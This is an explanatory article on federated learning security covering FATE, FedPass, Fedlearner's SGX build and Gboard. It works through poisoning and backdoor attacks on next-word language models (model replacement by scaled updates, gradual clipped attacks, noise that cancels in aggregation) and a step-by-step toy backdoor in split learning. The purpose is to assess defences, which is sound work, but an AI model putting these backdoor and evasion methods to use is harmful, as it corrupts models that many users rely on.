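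### FATE's encrypted layer and FedPass

FATE also offers split neural networks, and protects the layer that joins the two parts. In the older version, described in FATE's *Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, the companies use homomorphic encryption and random numbers for this layer. The active party holds the layer's parameters only as the true values minus a running total of random numbers that the passive party keeps. This makes it much harder for the merchant to recover the platform's features.

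Encryption does less to protect the merchant's labels. The passive party trains its lower layers on its own computers without encryption, so at the end of each step it decrypts the gradient for its own embedding. That gradient is the same kind of signal that revealed Ida as a buyer. Encryption therefore protects the gradient in transit but does not hide it from the passive party, which is the party that would steal the labels.

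Version 2 replaced this with two options, according to FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial*. One is SSHE, which FATE also uses for coordinator-free logistic regression. The passive party still trains its own lower layers with an ordinary algorithm, so it probably still sees the gradients for its embeddings.

SSHE is also slow. In the tutorial, two parties on one computer trained a tiny network on 569 patient records. Three passes took 58 seconds, which is about 29 records per second. At that rate, one pass over Criteo's 45 million records would take 18 days. A company would use faster machines and larger batches, but SSHE doesn't run on graphics processors.

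The other option is WeBank's FedPass, which does run on ordinary neural network software. Each party adds a layer that multiplies its numbers by a scale and adds a bias, both of which depend on random secret values called passports. With a scale of 1.5 and a bias of −1, for example, 2 stays 2 but 4 becomes 5. A different passport would give different results. The tutorial's example gives each party 1,000 passports.

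The passports obscure both the embeddings and the gradients. In the advertising example, a secret scale on the merchant's side would multiply the gradient as well. If Jon's scale were 10 and Ida's 0.5, their gradients would have almost the same length, 0.5 and 0.475. A negative scale would reverse the gradient's direction. This is a plausible defence against both gradient attacks, and it takes far less computation than encryption.

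The tutorial promises "robust privacy protection without compromising on model performance" but measures neither privacy nor performance. The privacy claim needs a test because, in the tutorial's own example, the active party receives 1,024 numbers for each 784-pixel image the passive party holds. An embedding that large can hold the entire image, so the image's secrecy depends on how well the passports disguise it. FedPass also leaves the passive party with trained lower layers, which are the starting point for model completion.

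Developers have to choose SSHE or FedPass in their code. The tutorial doesn't explain what protection remains if they choose neither, so they should always choose one.

### What Fedlearner documents

Fedlearner's public documentation describes no comparable protection. The README on GitHub mentions no defence. CCZoo's guide *Vertical Federated Learning* describes a training step in which the active party calculates the gradient and passes it to the passive party, but it doesn't mention noise. One of the privacy examples in the project's repository calculates a model's AUC under label differential privacy, which protects labels while companies evaluate a model but not while they train it.

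ByteDance's researchers discovered the leak and proposed remedies, but there is no public evidence that Fedlearner applies any of them by default. A merchant should check in the source code whether the software changes the gradients before sending them.

The guide's own solution is a version of Fedlearner that runs inside Intel's SGX hardware protection and is built from a separate branch of the code. Before training, each company enters the fingerprint of the other's program in a settings file. When the two programs connect, each checks the other's attestation and refuses the connection if the fingerprint doesn't match. The gradients then pass from one protected program to the other, and the platform's engineers can't read them in the machine's memory. The software also encrypts the finished model files.

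If the hardware is secure, this blocks the length and direction attacks without adding noise. It doesn't block clustering or model completion if the platform later runs its lower layers outside SGX. The platform also has physical access to its own machine, which is a weakness of the single-TEE version of SecureBoost too.

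## Dishonest participants: poisoned updates and false inputs

Encryption, masks and noise keep a participant's data secret, but they don't ensure that it is genuine. In a poisoning attack, a participant sends an update that wasn't computed from real data, or enters false records into a protocol that still runs as designed.

Some attackers want to lower the model's accuracy for everyone, while others want a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on inputs they choose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a keyboard that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word. The model otherwise works normally, and one rare phrase hardly affects average typing speed, so the live tests that Google runs before a launch would probably miss the backdoor.

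### How one update can outweigh the rest

Suppose the server in the averaging example gives all three phones equal weight, and an attacker who controls A wants to move the model from w = 2 to w = 5. The server will divide the sum by three, so the attacker triples the required change of +3 and sends +9. B and C send −0.2 and +0.3 as before, and the average is (9 − 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ +3.03. The new model is w ≈ 5.03, very close to the attacker's target.

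Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their tests, one attacker in a single round could make the model give the attacker's answer on 100% of the backdoor inputs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who manipulated their updates reached 50% success. It took 400 attackers to get the same result when they could only falsify their training data.

The clipping that Gboard uses for differential privacy (DP) is a strong defence against this. With a clip norm of 0.3, clipping reduces A's +9 to +0.3, the same value it gives for A's honest update of +0.6. In a round of 6,500 phones, A can then move the average by at most about 0.00005.

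Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction. An honest phone's update reflects everything its owner typed, while an attacker can use the full permitted length for one phrase. If 65 of the 6,500 phones work together, they can push the model toward that phrase by up to 1% of the clip norm in every round. Honest phones counteract this only if their owners type something similar. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that attackers who take part in several rounds might find better strategies.

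DP also limits the harm one phone can do, because its guarantee applies to backdoors as well as memorised secrets. With ε = 0.994, the best guarantee in Gboard's earlier system, A can make a given backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely, as long as A's updates stay within the clip norm and A takes part no more often than the calculation assumes. But the ρ for a group of cooperating phones grows with the square of the group's size, so a hundred phones would raise the Brazilian model's ρ from 0.014 to 140, which is too weak a guarantee to limit backdoors meaningfully.

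### Secure aggregation hides the poison too

In Gboard's federated training, each phone clips its own update, so a modified phone could skip this step. A server that can read individual updates can clip them again when they arrive, but secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to a participant.

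In the earlier secure aggregation example, honest phones turned their updates into whole numbers from 0 to 60, and the total wrapped around at 181. B and C contributed 10 and 60. If A contributes 110 instead of 60, the total is 180, which the server decodes as an average of +0.3 instead of +0.13. A's masked message still looks as random as any other, so the server can't tell from it that A's number is out of range.

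Wrapping stops A from pushing the total any higher, but A has used up the whole range meant for three phones. In a large round, a single phone could use up the range meant for thousands. It would need a rough estimate of the other phones' total to avoid wrapping around, and it could get one from how the model changed in recent rounds.

A possible solution is a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it:

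1. The phone commits to its number, in a form that hides the number but prevents the phone from changing it later.
2. It also commits to each binary digit of the number. For 60, these are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.
3. It proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that together the digits make up the committed number.
4. It proves that this is the number in its masked message.

Six binary digits can represent at most 63, so A could not submit 110 as a valid contribution. Enforcing a clip norm would also require the phone to prove that the sum of the squares of all its numbers is within a limit.

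Proving that an update is small enough takes a lot of work, because a model with 2.4 million parameters at 21 bits each has about 50 million bits. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* names Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, as a candidate, but leaves an efficient version to further research. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Google's white paper, doesn't mention range proofs. Even a perfect range proof would show only that an update is small enough, not that it comes from real typing.

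### What Gboard checks about a phone

Gboard's main barrier against fake participants is the attestation token that each phone presents. According to the white paper, the token comes from an internal service similar to Google's Play Integrity API, which app developers use to check that requests come from a genuine app on a genuine Android device. The token should stop most simulated phones and altered copies of the keyboard.

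The token provides evidence about the phone and the app, but not about the training. An attacker who gets past it could send any update, skip the clipping and ignore the timer that spaces out a phone's contributions. The server would struggle to notice a phone that returned too often, because the anonymity that protects honest users also hides attackers.

An attacker can also leave the phone unmodified and have a script type the same phrase into the real keyboard thousands of times. The token would still be valid, because it doesn't cover what is typed. But the phone would still clip its update, so the attacker would need many phones to have much effect on the model.

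### How many phones an attacker could control

Many studies of poisoning assume that attackers control a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1% plausible for attackers who falsify data, and 0.01% for attackers who control the phone completely. (Two of the four researchers work at Google.)

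They then tested attacks designed to reduce accuracy, with plain averaging and no defence:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of participants send false data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shoppers by purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss from false updates on a handwriting task, 10 percentage points in one place and about 2 in another. With clipping, the loss at these shares was no more than 1 point on any task.

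This is good evidence that a small group of attackers can't ruin a clipped model, but weaker evidence that Gboard is safe in general. Much of the robustness in the experiments came from sampling. With 34,000 participants and 50 in each round, the three or four attackers would appear in only about one round in 200. A Gboard round has 6,500 phones, so if an attacker controlled 0.01% of phones, at least one of them would take part in almost half of all rounds, and Gboard would have to rely mostly on clipping for protection.

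Google also trains separate models for different languages and countries, so some models train on far fewer than a billion phones. Portugal has about 0.83 million Gboard users, and 0.01% of that is 83 phones. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, those phones would cost about $2,000, although the attacker would still need to defeat attestation and reverse-engineer the training software.

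Most importantly, they tested attacks on accuracy, not backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, also 0.01%, were enough to make a backdoor work half the time when updates were not clipped.

Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone able to control so many phones could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. This argument is persuasive if the attacker wants to make a competitor's keyboard slightly worse, but less so if the attacker wants to put a brand name or a political slogan in front of millions of people, because a backdoor also reaches phones the attacker doesn't control.

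### Newer evidence on backdoors

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, compared attacks and defences under the same conditions. On an image task with 100 participants, 10 of them attackers, they measured how often the backdoor worked:

| Attack | Plain averaging | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates in a single round | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Repeated small updates, fixed image pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% |
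| Repeated small updates, optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Repeated small updates, optimised pattern (IBA) | 100% | 100% |

Clipping stopped the single scaled attack but had little effect on the gradual ones. The optimised patterns partly exploit weaknesses the model already had, since such a pattern succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned updates.

Dao and colleagues also backdoored a next-word model trained on Reddit comments to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and was still working 200 rounds after the attack ended. In this test, too, 10% of participants were attackers, and the description mentions no clipping. An older study, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), tested clipping against backdoors in models trained on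 Reddit comments. Three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time, and adding a small amount of noise reduced the success of two of them only to 57% and 55%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, partly support the more sceptical view. They limited attackers to 1–10% of participants, selected participants at random, banned scaled updates, and simulated slow phones and poor connections. Attacks that had seemed reliable became erratic, especially on tabular data. One attack on shopping records worked only at a setting where the model's normal accuracy also collapsed, which any operator would notice. However, backdoors still worked well on several image and text tasks.

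Noise can even help attackers. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), malicious participants added noise that hid each poisoned update but cancelled out in the total, like the masks in secure aggregation. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. It works in systems where participants add the noise, but in Gboard the server has added most or all of it.

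None of the three recent studies tested the attack that matters most for Gboard, in which a few dozen phones send clipped updates over thousands of large training rounds to target one rare phrase. A crude attack on Gboard's accuracy looks impractical, but a hidden backdoor in the model for a language with few speakers remains a plausible risk.

### When phones upload data instead of updates

In Gboard's 2026 system, phones upload encrypted training examples, and a public program in protected hardware calculates and clips the updates. A modified phone can therefore no longer send an arbitrary update or skip the clipping, but it can still upload sentences that nobody typed.

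Attackers who can only supply false sentences are weaker than those who can manipulate updates directly, because a manipulated update can contain any numbers, including ones that no text could produce. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, attackers limited to false text needed 50 times as many participants. The program can also limit how much text it uses from each upload, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found highly effective against false data.

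But nobody at Google can read the uploads to look for suspicious phrases, so any filter has to be part of the public program, where attackers can study it. Google may also load private routines to process each user's data. These routines are a worry for auditors, but they could hide the filter from attackers. Daly and colleagues don't discuss false uploads.

### Companies that average their models

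Horizontal training in FATE has far fewer participants, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider companies unlikely to send manipulated updates, because they have contracts, professionally maintained software and a lot to lose. In their test with 50 organisations, false data from a small share of the customers had no effect, because honest data diluted it.

When only two companies train together, a false update is not diluted this way. Suppose bank A's honest update is +0.4 and bank B's is +0.2, for an average of +0.3. If A sends −1.0 instead, both banks receive an average of −0.4. A knows what it sent, so it can work out that B's update was +0.2 and apply the correct average of +0.3 to its own model, while B is left with a damaged one.

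Chen, Zhao and colleagues list the protections of 14 federated learning platforms. Only three offer a way to combine updates that resists poisoning, and neither FATE nor Fedlearner is among them. Such methods would be of little use to two banks anyway. Krum, for example, chooses the update closest to the others, so it works only if most participants are honest.

### False scores and embeddings in vertical learning

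In vertical learning, there are no similar updates to compare, because only the shop has its data. Suppose Ben applies for another loan. The bank's partial score is −0.44 and the shop's is +1.8, so the model gives an 80% probability that Ben will fall behind. If the shop reports 0 instead, the probability drops to 39%. The shop would have a motive to do this if Ben wanted the loan to buy its goods.

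SecureBoost has the same weakness. When the bank asks which side of a split Ben belongs on, it can't check the shop's answer. During training, it can check that the sums for each of the shop's features add up to the same total, which it already knows. This would expose invented sums, but not a shop that moved customers from one bin to another.

In a split neural network, the platform can use the gradients it receives to choose a false embedding. In the advertising example, Ida's gradient was (−0.57, −0.76), so moving an embedding in the opposite direction, (3, 4), raises the predicted probability of a sale. If the platform sends (3, 4) for Jon, the merchant's layer calculates 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 3 = 2, and Jon's probability rises from 5% to 88%. A merchant that pays more for adverts shown to likely buyers would then overpay. The merchant could reject embeddings far outside the usual range,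 but a careful platform would stay within that range.

The platform can also plant a backdoor during training. In a toy version, the embedding has a third number that is normally zero, and the merchant's parameter for it starts at zero as well:

1. The platform identifies some buyers from the gradients, or uses buyers it already knows.
2. It sets the third number to 1 for those users only.
3. With a step size of 0.1, the first such buyer raises the merchant's parameter by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.
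4. After about 40 buyers like Ida, the parameter is close to 3 if nothing else in the model changes.
5. The platform can now set the third number to 1 for Jon, which raises Jon's probability from 5% to about 50%.

Nothing looks wrong for other users, because their third number is still zero. The platform can't change labels, so it needs to know who some of the buyers are. Defences against label inference therefore make this backdoor harder to plant, but they don't stop a platform that has its own list of buyers.

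The merchant could also cheat by calculating its gradients for a different purpose, such as predicting which users are pregnant, using a few users whose status it already knows. The platform's layers would then learn to produce embeddings that reveal pregnancy, while the platform would see only ordinary-looking gradients.

### Why the security definitions don't cover this

A platform that alters its embeddings or a bank that plants markers in encrypted gradients breaks the protocol, so FATE's security claims don't cover it. A shop that edits its order records before training can still follow every step of the protocol correctly. The security definition that Liu and colleagues use for FATE covers what each party may learn, not whether the model is right.

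Stronger cryptography doesn't solve this either. As with invented customers in record matching, it can force the shop to calculate correctly with its records, but it can't ensure that those records are true.

Protected hardware doesn't prevent false inputs either. Daly and colleagues describe OpenFL, an Intel system that runs training inside SGX at each participant, so that the server can check the participant's program before accepting its update. The SGX version of Fedlearner also lets each company check the other's program. If the hardware is secure, a platform can't replace the program that calculates its embeddings, but it can still give that program false click data.

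### Contracts and audits

A contract can require each company to keep an exact copy of the data it used. Before training, the shop could give the bank a hash of its order table combined with a secret random string. The hash reveals nothing about the orders, but the shop can't later show an auditor a different table, because its hash wouldn't match. The auditor can compare a sample of the table with invoices and delivery records.

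The size of the sample matters less than how widespread the fraud is. If 5% of the records are false, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the shop lied about only 10 of 100,000 customers, a sample of the same size has about a 1% chance of finding one. A contract can also reduce the motive to lie, for example by not tying the shop's payment to the number of loans the bank approves.

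The bank can also check the shop's scores without the shop's cooperation, because it eventually learns who repaid. For the loans it approved only because of those scores, it can compare the predicted share of late payers with the actual share. A large gap would justify a full audit, but by then the bank would already have made the loans.
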